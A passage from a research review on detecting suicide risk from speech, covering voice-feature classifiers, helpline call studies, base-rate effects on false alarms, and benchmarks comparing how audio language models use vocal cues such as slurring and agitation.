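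A classifier that used the patients' grammar, types of words and emotional vocabulary had an AUC of 0.687, somewhat higher than for the voice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the depression score raised the AUC to 0.745, significantly better than the score alone, so the patients' choice of words contained information that the questionnaire lacked. The researchers did not test the voice together with the depression score, so their study cannot show whether the voice would also have added information. They also corrected the transcripts by hand, and an assistant that relied on automatic transcription might do worse.

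Lyu and colleagues did not measure depression or anxiety in the students. The students with suicidal thoughts had more variable pitch than the others, whereas depression usually makes pitch flatter. This is some evidence that the classifier detected more than depression. However, anxiety could explain the more variable pitch, because arousal can make pitch unsteady. The group with suicidal thoughts was also about a year older on average, a small but statistically significant difference.

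There is also little evidence that the voice reveals thoughts that people hide. All four studies relied on questionnaires or interviews to decide who was at risk, so someone who concealed their thoughts could end up in the low-risk group. Lyu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by excluding students who scored high on a measure of concealment. This made the labels more reliable, but it removed the people voice analysis is supposed to help most. To test the idea properly, researchers would need recordings of people who denied having suicidal thoughts and were later found to have had them at the time.

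### Changes in one person's voice over time

People's voices differ for many reasons unrelated to mood, including sex, age and throat size. Comparing each person with their own earlier recordings removes much of this variation. Min and colleagues tried this with 77 patients who returned after two months. They defined worsening as a rise of at least 25% in the score for suicidal thoughts, or a suicide attempt or self-injury since the first visit. By this definition, 22 patients had worsened.

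A classifier that used changes in the voice was 79% accurate, compared with 71% for labelling nobody as worse, and had an AUC of 0.67. The researchers then applied the classifier to changes between the second and fourth months, using the 55 patients who attended both visits. It identified only 4 of the 17 who had got worse, and its AUC fell to 0.56. Its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 69% for labelling nobody as worse.

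The definition of worsening may have contributed to this. A patient whose score rose from 3 to 4 counted as worse, but one whose score rose from 15 to 18 did not, although the second patient was in much greater distress. Changes in medication may also have contributed. In the first two months, doctors had on average raised the dose of antipsychotic drugs for patients who got worse and lowered it for the others. These drugs can affect the voice, so the classifier may have detected a change in medication. Between the second and fourth months, when the classifier failed, dose changes did not differ between the two groups.

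Liu and colleagues saw patients again after four weeks. Of the 95 who returned, 55 were still depressed enough to include, and 17 of those were at high risk. The researchers tested only classifiers based on words, which had an AUC of 0.774 with the depression score and 0.720 without it, both slightly higher than in the original test. But the follow-up did not test whether a recording could predict later risk, because the new recordings and the new risk ratings came from the same visit.

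The follow-up test was also easier than it appears. The researchers had retrained the classifiers on all 248 original patients, including the 55 who returned, and only 11 of the 55 had moved between the high-risk and low-risk groups. A classifier that had learned how a particular patient usually talks could therefore often be correct by repeating the label from four weeks earlier. Testing new patients, or reporting results separately for the 11 whose risk had changed, would be more informative.

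### One set of recordings, 1,764 analyses

Marie and colleagues list AUCs from 0.62 to 0.985, excluding the 0.56 from the later Seoul visits. *Multiverse analysis of machine learning* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how results can differ so much. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of a set of reasonable methods and report all the results.

The team used the recordings of the same 96 students. They tried two ways of putting features on a common scale, six ways of selecting features, every number of features from 10 to 30, and seven types of classifier, which makes

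2 × 6 × 21 × 7 = 1,764 analyses.

The researchers always kept each student's recordings together, so that no student was in both the training and test groups. The AUC still ranged from 0.508 to 0.856, with a mean of 0.727. The results varied too much to meet the standard for stable performance that the researchers had set in advance.

The type of classifier mattered most. Random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, averaged an AUC of 0.789, while neural networks averaged 0.631. The other choices changed the average by less than 0.03. Someone experienced with small data sets would probably have avoided a neural network, and random forests alone had a narrower range, from 0.692 to 0.830. Even so, a team that published only its best analysis could have reported 0.856, and another team with the same recordings could have concluded that the voice is almost useless. The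 AUC of 0.813 in the team's smartphone study is near the top of the range.

The team found that the features were more stable than the classifiers. They took the ten features most useful across all the analyses, mostly measures of pitch variation and MFCCs, and tested each one's association with suicidal thoughts in 24 ways. The association was statistically significant in 237 of the 240 tests, and no feature's association changed direction.

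This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had chosen the ten features because they separated these 96 students, so further tests on the same students were likely to succeed. Only 80 of the 240 tests are distinct, because the researchers ran each analysis with the feature on three different scales, and rescaling cannot change this kind of result. Testing new participants would be a much better check.

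### Other reasons for high scores

*Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers* (Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer, 2022) reported a score of 0.985 on helpline calls, well above the best result in the multiverse analysis, which varied only the method. This score is the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, unlike the AUC used elsewhere in this report. Guessing would score about 0.27 on this measure in this sample, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary AUC. The study's ordinary AUC was even higher, at 1.0. However, the researchers had removed all moderate-risk calls, so the classifier only had to distinguish callers in imminent danger from those at low risk.

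Scores can also be too high when recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test groups. If 12 of 16 recordings from someone with suicidal thoughts go into the training group, a classifier can recognise the voice in the other four and repeat the label. The smartphone study prevented this. Min and colleagues treated repeated recordings of the same patient as independent when they compared patients with each other, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their AUC of 0.62 might have been lower with new patients.

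Microphones and telephone lines can also affect the measurements. Min and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used one type of recorder in a quiet room, so differences in equipment are unlikely to explain their results. The students used their own phones, which is closer to how people use voice assistants but lets differences between phones affect the features. According to Iyer and Meyer, traditional telephone lines remove frequencies below about 300 Hz, including the fundamental frequency, and can make software overestimate the first formant by as much as 13%. In the study of adolescents that Marie and colleagues describe, the first formant of the vowel "i" differed by 9% between those at risk and the others, so a telephone line could change this feature more than suicide risk does.

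Because of such differences, a classifier needs testing on recordings another team made elsewhere. Marie and colleagues report that classifiers for suicidal thoughts did poorly when tested across several data sets, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.68.

A shared test would also make methods easier to compare. The SpeechWellness Challenge, which began in 2025, gives research teams the same recordings and measures of success. The recordings come from 600 Chinese adolescents who spoke freely, read aloud and described emotional expressions. Because the data are shared, teams cannot raise their scores by choosing an easier comparison group, and if the organisers withhold the test labels, teams cannot adjust their methods to fit them. Good results would still need to be confirmed in adults, in other languages and over the telephone.

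### From a clinic to a general-purpose assistant

Researchers often recruit equal numbers of people with and without suicidal thoughts, which makes a classifier's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The best classifier in the smartphone study flagged 35 of the 48 students with suicidal thoughts and 10 of the 48 without them, so 78% of its alarms were correct. But the team had found the 48 students with suicidal thoughts in a pool of 715. If the remaining 667 had resembled the comparison group, the classifier would have flagged about 139 of them, and only 20% of its alarms would have been correct.

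The share of people at risk is much smaller among users of a general-purpose assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate leaves out people who don't reveal their suicidal thoughts, so the share with any suicidal thoughts could be several times higher.

In *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, Belouali, Gupta and colleagues (2021) collected 588 recordings from 124 veterans through a mobile app. Their classifier, which used both voice and words, had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 70%. These figures may be too high for new speakers, because Min and colleagues mention the study as another example of treating repeated recordings as independent. The table combines the figures with the shares above for groups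 of 100,000 people.

| Share at risk | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15% | 129 | 29,955 | 0.4% |
| 1.5% | 1,290 | 29,550 | 4.2% |
| 30% | 25,800 | 21,000 | 55% |

When 0.15% of the people screened are at high risk, about 0.4% of alarms are correct, compared with 55% when 30% are at high risk. The higher share is realistic for a psychiatric clinic, since 17 of the 55 patients in Liu and colleagues' follow-up were at high risk.

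An alarm from this classifier multiplies the odds that someone is at risk, whatever they were before, by about 2.9, which is its sensitivity (0.86) divided by its false-positive rate (0.30). When 0.15% of people are at risk, the odds are about 1 to 666 before an alarm and 1 to 232 after one. For half of the alarms in that group to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9% at the same sensitivity. None of the four newer studies came close to this.

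A general-purpose assistant that acted on every alarm would interrupt about 30% of its users, nearly all of them unnecessarily. In a clinic, an alarm could help staff decide whom to see first. But where 30% of patients are at risk, about 8% of those the classifier does not flag are at risk too, so staff would still need to ask every patient about suicidal thoughts.

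## Risk classification on recordings of helpline calls

Recordings of helpline calls are the closest available evidence to a person in crisis speaking to a voice assistant. The callers were seeking help, chose their own words, and spoke over ordinary telephone lines. But a trained counsellor was listening and asking questions, which affected what callers said and how researchers labelled the calls.

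Two studies classified the sound of the caller's voice. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, used calls to a hotline in north-west China, and Iyer and colleagues used calls to two Australian services. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, classified transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline. Chiba and colleagues also used transcripts, but added written notes about the voice.

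| Study | Calls | Who assigned the label | What the classifier received | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 164, Chinese | The counsellor, checked by two raters | Short clips of the caller's voice | 75% accuracy |
| Iyer and colleagues | 281, English | The counsellor, checked by psychologists | 40-millisecond slices of the caller's voice | 280 of 281 callers correct |
| Ma and colleagues | 383, Levantine Arabic | The counsellor | Transcripts in Arabic or in English translation | 12 (Arabic) or 16 (English) of 18 high-risk test calls found |
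| Chiba and colleagues | 154, Mandarin | Two senior experts | Transcripts with notes on the voice | Macro F1 of 0.802 |

### The sound of the caller's voice

Su and colleagues started with 525 calls about suicide and kept the 164 in which the caller spoke clearly and two raters agreed on the risk. Low-risk callers had suicidal thoughts but no plan. High-risk callers had a plan and were carrying it out or preparing to do so within 72 hours, or had attempted suicide in the past two weeks. The researchers extracted 273 clips, averaging about six seconds each, in which callers talked about suicide. The hotline had recorded the two speakers on separate channels, so the researchers could discard the counsellor's voice.

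The best of four classifiers was 49% accurate when using 50 common acoustic features, such as pitch and MFCCs. The researchers then calculated 6,373 features, many of them statistics on how the sound changes during a clip, and kept the 50 most closely related to the risk label. A random forest using these 50 features was 75% accurate and found 76% of the high-risk clips.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The published percentages imply a test set of about 57 clips, 21 of them high-risk, so labelling every clip low-risk would have been about 63% accurate. The other three classifiers scored between 58% and 63%. The researchers used the risk labels to choose the second set of features but not the first, which gave the second set an advantage, and a larger one if the test clips influenced the choice. Age may also have helped the classifier. Callers aged 12 to 18 supplied 43%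 of the high-risk clips but 26% of the low-risk ones, and the researchers did not control for age or sex.

An assistant could not use this classifier alone, because people had to find the passages about suicide first. The classifier then estimated how serious the risk was.

Iyer and colleagues compared 204 callers at low risk with 77 at imminent risk, who had confirmed that they had suicidal thoughts, a plan and the means to carry it out. Psychologists who did not know the original ratings then reassessed the calls with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The classifier labelled 40-millisecond slices of speech, each shorter than a typical vowel, and got 99.85% of 470,032 right. All 700 errors came from one caller, so the result amounts to 280 correct decisions out of 281, which is much less evidence than 470,032 separate decisions would be.

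Such a high score is hard to reconcile with the study's other analysis, in which the voice measurements explained only 12% of the variation in risk between speech segments. Su and colleagues consider the slice-by-slice method unusual and call for further validation on separate test data. The source of the calls may also have helped the classifier, because 15 of the imminent-risk recordings came from an emergency number and none of the low-risk ones did. This cannot explain the whole result, because the other 62 imminent-risk calls came from the counselling service.

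The classifier missed one caller, who had swallowed a "large amount of sleeping tablets". The caller spoke at a slow-to-normal pace, showed little emotion and answered every question, much like many low-risk callers. Someone in the middle of an overdose may therefore sound calm, and an assistant would have to recognise the danger from the words. For this reason, Iyer and colleagues suggest also analysing the transcript.

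### Arabic calls and English translations

Ma and colleagues used only text, because a voice can identify a caller and the recordings had to stay at the helpline. A speech recogniser from the Whisper family transcribed the calls on site, and other software removed names. The researchers then used a language model to translate each transcript into English.

The labels came from five questions on the Columbia scale, which counsellors ask during the call. A wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide put a call in the "at-risk" category. Thoughts of a method, some intent to act, or a specific plan with intent made a call "high-risk". A call could belong to both categories, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each.

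The test used 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. After training on helpline transcripts, a large language model specialised in Arabic found 12 of the 18 and raised 3 false alarms, with an AUC of 0.906. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model that worked from English translations, found 16 after training and raised 6 false alarms, with an AUC of 0.926. Before training, the Arabic model had found none of the high-risk calls and Llama had found 11.

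These two results differ in both model and language, so the researchers also ran five models on both versions of the calls for a fairer comparison. Four of the five found more high-risk calls in English than in Arabic, and the fifth found the same number. This may be because the models were trained on much more English text. The comparison is imprecise because only 18 calls were positive, and the confidence intervals for the two main sensitivities overlap widely (44% to 84% in Arabic and 67% to 97% in English).

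The best models identified high-risk calls more accurately than at-risk ones, although high-risk calls were rarer. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because high-risk callers mention a method or plan directly, whereas milder suicidal thoughts sound much like general distress. The study included only calls of five to ten minutes. The researchers did not measure the speech recogniser's word error rate, so the models may have missed some calls because of transcription errors.

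### Writing vocal cues into the transcript

Chiba and colleagues combined words and voice. Their 154 calls lasted 39 minutes on average, and the experts had classified 55 as no crisis, 42 as low crisis and 57 as medium-to-high crisis. The system worked in four steps:

1. It divided each call into five-minute chunks and transcribed them.
2. An audio model, Step-Audio-R1, listened for emotions and their vocal signs and added notes to the transcript, such as "Trembling voice, obvious sobbing, low volume".
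3. A language model with seven billion parameters, trained on other calls from the same collection, read each chunk and chose a crisis level.
4. The level chosen for the most chunks became the result for the call.

During training, the language model also learned to reproduce explanations of the correct labels. A larger model had written these explanations using the criteria of a crisis assessment form.

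The researchers used cross-validation, testing on a different fifth of the calls, or "fold", each time. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three crisis levels. Random guessing would score about 0.33. The table also gives the standard deviation across the five folds.

| Version | Macro F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.802 | 0.062 |
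| Without explanations in training | 0.785 | 0.075 |
| Without vocal notes | 0.761 | 0.088 |
| Numerical emotion features in place of notes | 0.760 | 0.065 |
| Without division into chunks | 0.702 | 0.105 |
| Audio model trained on the same calls | 0.551 | 0.079 |
| Acoustic features alone | 0.471 | 0.062 |
| Larger language model with notes but no training on calls | 0.371 | not given |

Removing the vocal notes lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, from 80.5% to 76.4%. That is about six of the 154 calls, or roughly one call per fold. The drop is smaller than the standard deviation across folds for either version.

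The benefit could still be real despite that spread, because some folds may contain harder calls, which would lower both scores. A small gain in every fold would be fairly convincing, unlike a large gain in just one, but the study reports only averages. The number of individual decisions that changed also matters. If adding the notes corrected six classifications and introduced no errors, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected 15 and introduced nine errors, the net gain would still be six, but an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The researchers also trained with a single random seed, and a different one could have changed a few classifications in either direction.

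Even a reliable gain would not prove that the voice was responsible. Step-Audio-R1 processed the words as well as the tone, so a note about "extreme sadness and helplessness" might partly summarise what the caller said. Chiba and colleagues do not report whether human listeners agreed with the notes. The version with numerical emotion features did no better than the plain transcript, though the researchers think they had too few calls to train it properly.

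The words clearly contributed most. The system scored 0.761 with plain transcripts, while the trained audio model scored only 0.551 even though it received both the words and the voice. The audio model must therefore have been worse at learning from so few calls. The classifier that used acoustic features alone scored 0.471, but this comparison is less informative about the notes because that classifier received no words and was a much simpler model.

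Written notes would suit a transcript pipeline, but this system classified each call only after it ended. An assistant has to respond within seconds, and the study does not report the system's accuracy after the first five minutes of a call.

### Counsellors' ratings and later suicide attempts

All four studies measure agreement with people who heard the call. *Predictive value of suicidal risk assessment* (Tong, Yin and colleagues, 2023) examines how well such ratings predict callers' later suicidal behaviour. Counsellors at a Beijing hotline scored 21,346 callers from 0 to 16, and researchers followed 8,869 of them for 12 months. Of those followed, 802 attempted or died by suicide. The rate was 15.1% among callers rated high-risk, 5.1% among those rated moderate-risk and 1.3% among those rated low-risk.

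The ratings therefore contained useful information, but a high-risk score had a sensitivity of only 56.4%, a specificity of 74.9% and a positive predictive value of 14.4%. A classifier that reproduced these counsellors' ratings perfectly would miss 44% of the callers who later attempted or died by suicide. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also note that the accuracy of risk scales can vary widely with the expertise of the person using them.

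Researchers can instead train a classifier to predict what happens after the call. In *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained speech models on recordings of 985 callers to the same hotline and tested them on 46 others, 20 of whom had shown suicidal behaviour during follow-up. In a separate text system, a small language model summarised each transcript and GPT-4 judged the risk from the summary. The text system had an F1 score of 75.0%, compared with 69.4% for the best speech models and 48.7% for the counsellors' scale.

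Flagging all 46 callers without using the recordings would have scored 60.6%, and the speech models did only moderately better. The confidence intervals for the best speech and text results overlap widely. The counsellors' score is not directly comparable because its published percentages fit 37 callers, not 46. The counsellors' specificity in this small group was 41%, far below the 75% that Tong and colleagues found.

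The text system identified 90% of those who later showed suicidal behaviour, with a specificity of 61.5%. The rates from Tong and colleagues imply that about 7% of all assessed callers later attempted or died by suicide. At that rate, about 15% of the text system's alarms would be correct, almost the same as for the counsellors' ratings. The system would identify more of the callers who later attempted or died by suicide, but it would flag about 42% of all callers, compared with 27% for the counsellors.

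In two of the cases that Chen and colleagues describe, the counsellor scored the caller 6, below the high-risk threshold of 8, and the caller later attempted suicide. The text system, GPT-4, rated only one of the two as high risk. It gave a score of 10 to a 24-year-old man who had lost his job and spoke of suicidal plans, but a 6 to a 13-year-old girl who sounded lost and hopeless and did not state a plan.

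Audible emotion may influence counsellors more than it predicts later behaviour. In *Establishment and psychometric characteristics of emotional words list for suicidal risk assessment* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), trained listeners labelled 11 emotions in 63 calls. The more despair they heard, the higher the counsellor's risk score tended to be (correlation 0.54). But only numbness differed significantly between callers who attempted suicide in the next 12 months and those who did not (p = 0.049). Eleven independent tests would have a 43% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no emotion were related to later attempts.

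*Deep Learning-Based Feature Fusion for Emotion Analysis and Suicide Risk Differentiation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an automatic emotion classifier. The classifier found an average of 37 negative passages per call from 22 people with later suicidal behaviour and 30 per call from 24 people without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both studies are too small to rule out a useful link, but a classifier trained on counsellors' ratings could score well by detecting despair without predicting attempts equally well.

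An assistant's more urgent task is to recognise present danger, and ratings are imperfect for that too. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* reports that, among callers whom staff had coded as non-suicidal and who were later followed up, nearly 12% reported suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Some of those thoughts may have begun after the call. Psychiatric News (2025) describes interviews with 437 callers whom counsellors had judged suicidal. Just over half said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their thoughts, so the label "suicidal" covered very different levels of danger.

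Risk can also change during a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) found that suicidality fell significantly between the beginning and end of calls to eight US centres. Chiba and colleagues trained their system to give every five-minute chunk the label of the whole call, so the last chunk of a call labelled as a crisis would also count as a crisis, even if the caller had become calmer by then.

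### Clues from call length and the counsellor

A classifier can also score well by using signs specific to helplines. In the data that Chiba and colleagues used, crisis calls tended to be longer. Their system could not measure length directly, because it classified one chunk at a time and then took a vote. But greetings and goodbyes fill more of a short call, so the content of the chunks could still reveal its length. This is less of a concern in the other studies. The clips that Su and colleagues used averaged 6.5 seconds for high risk and 6.3 seconds for low risk, and Ma and colleagues limited the length of their calls. None of the studies reports testing a classifier on call length alone, which would show how well length predicts risk.

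The counsellor's words are probably a stronger clue. In the Lebanese calls, the answers to the counsellor's questions determined the label, and the transcript would normally contain them. A model could therefore find the reply to a question about a plan instead of inferring risk from the rest of the conversation. Whether the counsellor asked a question may also be informative, because the scale's rules let counsellors skip some items depending on earlier answers. The models still made many errors on the at-risk category, so they did not use these clues perfectly, perhaps because faulty transcription hid some of the answers.

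When counsellors at the Beijing hotline judge that a caller is at imminent risk, they may make a safety plan or contact the caller's family or the police. A transcript could therefore show that the counsellor was alarmed even without the caller's words. Chiba and colleagues removed the counsellor's voice when they tested acoustic features alone, but they don't describe doing so for the full system. Training one classifier on the counsellor's words and another on the caller's would separate the two influences.

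Su and colleagues used only the caller's channel to exclude the counsellor's voice. The Australian recordings had a single channel, so the reviewers selected passages with as little of the counsellor's voice as possible. Even when the counsellor's voice is excluded, a caller's tone may reflect what the counsellor has just said.

### Callers who know the listener is an AI

None of these studies recorded people talking to a machine. Iyer and colleagues suggest that their method could assess callers after a short exchange with a triage chatbot, but they developed it on calls answered by people. People who know they are talking to an AI might disclose suicidal thoughts sooner because no person will judge them, or later because they do not expect help. They might also cry less, give shorter answers or speak as if giving commands.

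In the Australian calls, both men and women spoke more quietly when they were at imminent risk. Many people in Liang and Wassink's survey said they speak louder when voice technology misunderstands them. A caller at imminent risk who did this could sound more like a low-risk caller to an acoustic classifier.

Explicit words should transfer better, because a plan to die means the same thing whoever hears it. But helpline counsellors often learn of such plans by asking, and an assistant that does not ask may never hear of them. In the Lebanese test, 73% of the high-risk alarms from the English transcripts were correct, but 30% of all the calls tested were high-risk. A far smaller share of a general-purpose assistant's users would be at high risk, so most alarms would be false.

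## Controlled comparisons of audio with transcript

A helpline caller who is about to act often says so and may also sound different, so a classifier's accuracy does not show whether it relied on the words or the voice. Without the notes on the voice, Chiba and colleagues' system classified only about six fewer of 154 calls correctly, too small a difference to settle the question. Controlled comparisons keep the words fixed and change only the format or voice in which the model receives them. Some researchers give a model the same utterance as a recording, as a transcript or as both. Others have people or software speak the same sentence in different voices and check whether the model's answer changes.

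### Therapy sessions with and without the sound

Hu, Ye and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *CBT-Audio* (2026). They collected 96 YouTube recordings demonstrating cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They extracted 1,802 patient turns, half of them shorter than ten seconds, from about 20 hours of audio. Ten openly available speech models rated the patient's distress in each turn from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed).

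Each model rated every turn once from the audio, once from a transcript and once from both. It always received the three preceding turns as text. Apart from some randomness in the models' answers, any difference between the three ratings had to come from the form of the input. Error was the average distance between a model's rating and a reference label.

Adding audio to the transcript reduced the error for eight of the ten models, and the reduction was statistically significant for four. The table shows those four and Ultravox, one of the two that did not improve.

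| Model | Audio only | Transcript only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.824 | 0.746 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.813 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.062 | 1.133 | 0.987 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.156 | 1.143 | 1.106 |
| Ultravox | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.895 |

Audio alone was significantly better than a transcript for three models and significantly worse for three. Qwen3-Omni did best with audio alone, and adding the transcript increased its error. Ultravox, which Billa found to behave much like a transcript pipeline, gained nothing from the audio.

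The gains were small. Gemma's error fell by 0.026, equivalent to one point on the five-point scale every 38 turns. Kimi-Audio's error fell by more, but its ratings also became less correlated with the labels, from 0.39 to 0.34. A model can lower its average error by shifting its ratings towards the common values, without getting better at distinguishing more distressed patients from less distressed ones. Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 improved clearly on both measures, which is better evidence that they used the voice.

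The significance tests treated all 1,802 turns as independent. But 38 of the 96 recordings appear from their titles to come from only four role-played courses of therapy, so the same few voices recur and the tests probably overstate how certain the gains are.

### Labels from a model that received the audio

The reference labels are a bigger problem because they came from another audio model, OpenAI's GPT-audio 1.5. For each turn, it described the patient's emotional state in a sentence or two, using tone, pace and voice quality as evidence. Software then chose the one of five distress levels whose definition was closest to that description. The researchers repeated this three times and took the middle result. A model that receives the audio is therefore more likely to agree with the label, whether or not the audio reveals how distressed the patient is.

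Five experts in clinical and mental health work rated 194 of the turns. Any two of them gave the same rating about half the time, and their overall agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their median rating differed from the label by 0.856 points on average. Gemma, the best model, had an average error of 0.720 over the full set, so it may have agreed with the labelling model more closely than the experts did. Hu and colleagues found that the ten models ranked in much the same order when judged by the experts' ratings. That supports the ranking but does not show that adding audio brings a model closer to the experts. A fairer test would compare the models' ratings, with and without audio, to the experts' ratings.

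Actors, trainees or clinicians played all the patients, and only one of the 96 titles mentions suicide. The study therefore measures how well models detect performed distress, most of it related to anxiety, low mood or low confidence.

### When the voice corrects the words and when it misleads

Individual turns show what the averages hide. The table gives the ratings by Gemma, Qwen3-Omni and Ultravox, in that order.

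| Patient's words | Label | Audio only | Transcript only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I don't really see the point anymore" | 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| "I feel proud" | 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| "That's a nine" | 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |

The first patient, a student who has missed a few lectures that week, hesitates and sounds close to tears. When given the audio, Qwen3-Omni and Ultravox raised their ratings from 3 to 4, closer to the label. The second patient has just finished a difficult exercise and speaks with a lifted, expressive voice. All three models overestimated her distress from the audio, apparently because they treated strong feeling as distress.

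The third patient laughs while rating how frightening it would be to start a car, and gives a number that usually means severe fear. Judged by the label, hearing the voice again corrected the impression given by the words. But people also laugh from nerves, so this kind of correction could be dangerous in a crisis, when someone might laugh while saying how many tablets they have taken. The one caller whom Iyer and colleagues' classifier missed had taken an overdose and sounded calm. Letting a distressed voice increase an assistant's concern would be safer than letting a cheerful voice cancel an explicit disclosure.

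### Neutral sentences in emotional voices

In therapy, the words usually contain some information about distress. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which the words don't indicate the emotion. Actors say fixed sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones, and a model chooses the emotion from a list. A model that always chose the most common emotion would score 16.9%.

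Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9% from the audio alone and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0%. When the models also received the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 41.7%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's fell to 19.8% and the other three models' scores fell by between one and four percentage points. The transcript only repeated words from the recording, and it probably drew the models towards "neutral", the answer that the words alone suggest. An assistant that receives both audio and a transcript could make the same mistake with a caller who says "I'm fine" in a despairing voice.

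The models did even worse on sounds without words, such as laughs, sighs and breathing. They scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. When a caller can only sob, such sounds are almost all the evidence an assistant has.

Sadness and fear are not the same as suicidal thoughts, and there does not appear to be a benchmark in which suicidal people speak neutral words. Actors could not supply the recordings, because nobody has established what a suicidal tone is. In the clinical studies, some at-risk groups had higher-pitched voices than the comparison group, while others had lower-pitched voices. The speakers would have to be people whose suicidal thoughts a clinician or counsellor had confirmed. This is feasible, since students with and without suicidal thoughts read the same 16 sentences in Lyu and colleagues' smartphone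 study. With the participants' consent, researchers could play such recordings to speech models and ask them to assess risk.

### Slurred and agitated requests

VoxSafeBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues described at the start, tests whether a speaker's voice changes the model's reply, which is different from testing whether the model can name an emotion. In the example of the speaker who wants to start a car and drive away, if the speaker sounds sober, the model should simply explain how. If the same words are slurred, it should point out that the speaker may be impaired and suggest taking a taxi or waiting.

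The researchers took several steps to make failures interpretable:

- A text model and then a human reviewer confirmed that each request was harmless when read without the audio.
- A speech synthesiser produced most of the voices, and the researchers discarded any clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong.
- Three people checked a sample of the clips and identified slurring in 98.0% and emotion in 91.2%.
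- Every model received a reminder that the speaker's identity, delivery and surroundings might matter, with no hint about the cue in a particular clip.

Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments largely agreed with those of human raters. A reply earned credit only if it mentioned the cue and then warned or redirected the speaker, or declined the request. In the agitated speech, angry speakers asked how to use dangerous tools, such as a kitchen knife they had just sharpened. The model being tested was supposed to acknowledge the anger and try to calm the speaker.

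The table compares these replies with answers to a direct question about the same clips, such as whether the speaker sounded more drunk or sober.

| Model | Slurring: identified when asked | Slurring: acknowledged in reply | Agitation: identified when asked | Agitation: acknowledged in reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% | 64.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.0% | 40.3% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
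| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 81.6% | 25.9% | 48.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 92.8% | 2.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-Audio answered 94.9% of the slurred requests as if the speaker were sober. On agitated speech, Gemini-3-Flash scored highest at 20.0%, acknowledging the agitation in 37.5% of the Chinese items but only 2.5% of the English ones. No model exceeded 5% in English.

Artificial voices do not explain the failures on agitated speech. When three people recorded the same scripts, the models' average score rose only from 5.5% to 8.5%. The researchers did not repeat the slurring task with human speakers. Their limit on transcription errors removed the least intelligible clips. The limit was necessary to isolate the effect of the voice, but a caller with severely slurred speech would present both an unusual voice and a faulty transcript.

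A cautious reply that never mentions the cue scores zero. Kimi-Audio answered only 17.5% of the agitated requests directly, but it scored 1.3% because nearly all its other replies were broken, off-topic or generic. This strict scoring is reasonable for crisis detection, because giving general advice about handling knives does not help an assistant find out whether an angry person intends to use one.

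### Detecting a cue and acting on it

A model that gives driving instructions to someone with slurred speech may have failed to detect the slurring, or may have detected it but not used it. It may also lack a suitable response to a drunk driver, even when the drinking is clear. These failures look the same to the user but need different fixes.

The direct questions test detection. GPT-4o-Audio identified slurring in 92.8% of the clips but acknowledged it in only 2.7% of its replies, so it rarely failed because it missed the slurring. The gap between detection and response was much smaller for Gemini-3-Pro. On agitated speech, GPT-4o-Audio identified the cue in only about a quarter of the clips, so many of its failures there could have been failures of detection. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognition and response in *Safety for Whom?*, where assistants receiving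 video and spoken requests often recognised a potential harm and still helped.

The detection scores probably overstate the models' ability to detect intoxication. Mimo-Audio, another model in the study, identified slurring only 6.1% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between "drunk" and "sober". This would be hard to explain if the clips included many sober voices, so the question seems to have measured only how often models recognised slurred speech. A model inclined to answer "drunk" would do well on it. Real intoxication is also subtler than a synthesised slur. The best classifier in Greer and colleagues' study was 61% accurate on people at the US driving limit.

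To test whether models knew what to do, Wang and colleagues wrote the cue into the transcript. Text models then responded suitably to 100% of the slurred requests and 88.8% of the agitated ones. These figures take the safest result from three models, so they show that a suitable response is within reach of current technology, but not that any one model would give it. The same-model comparison is more informative:

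| Model and cue | Cue only in the voice | Cue written out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Pro, slurring | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, agitation | 16.3% | 32.0% |
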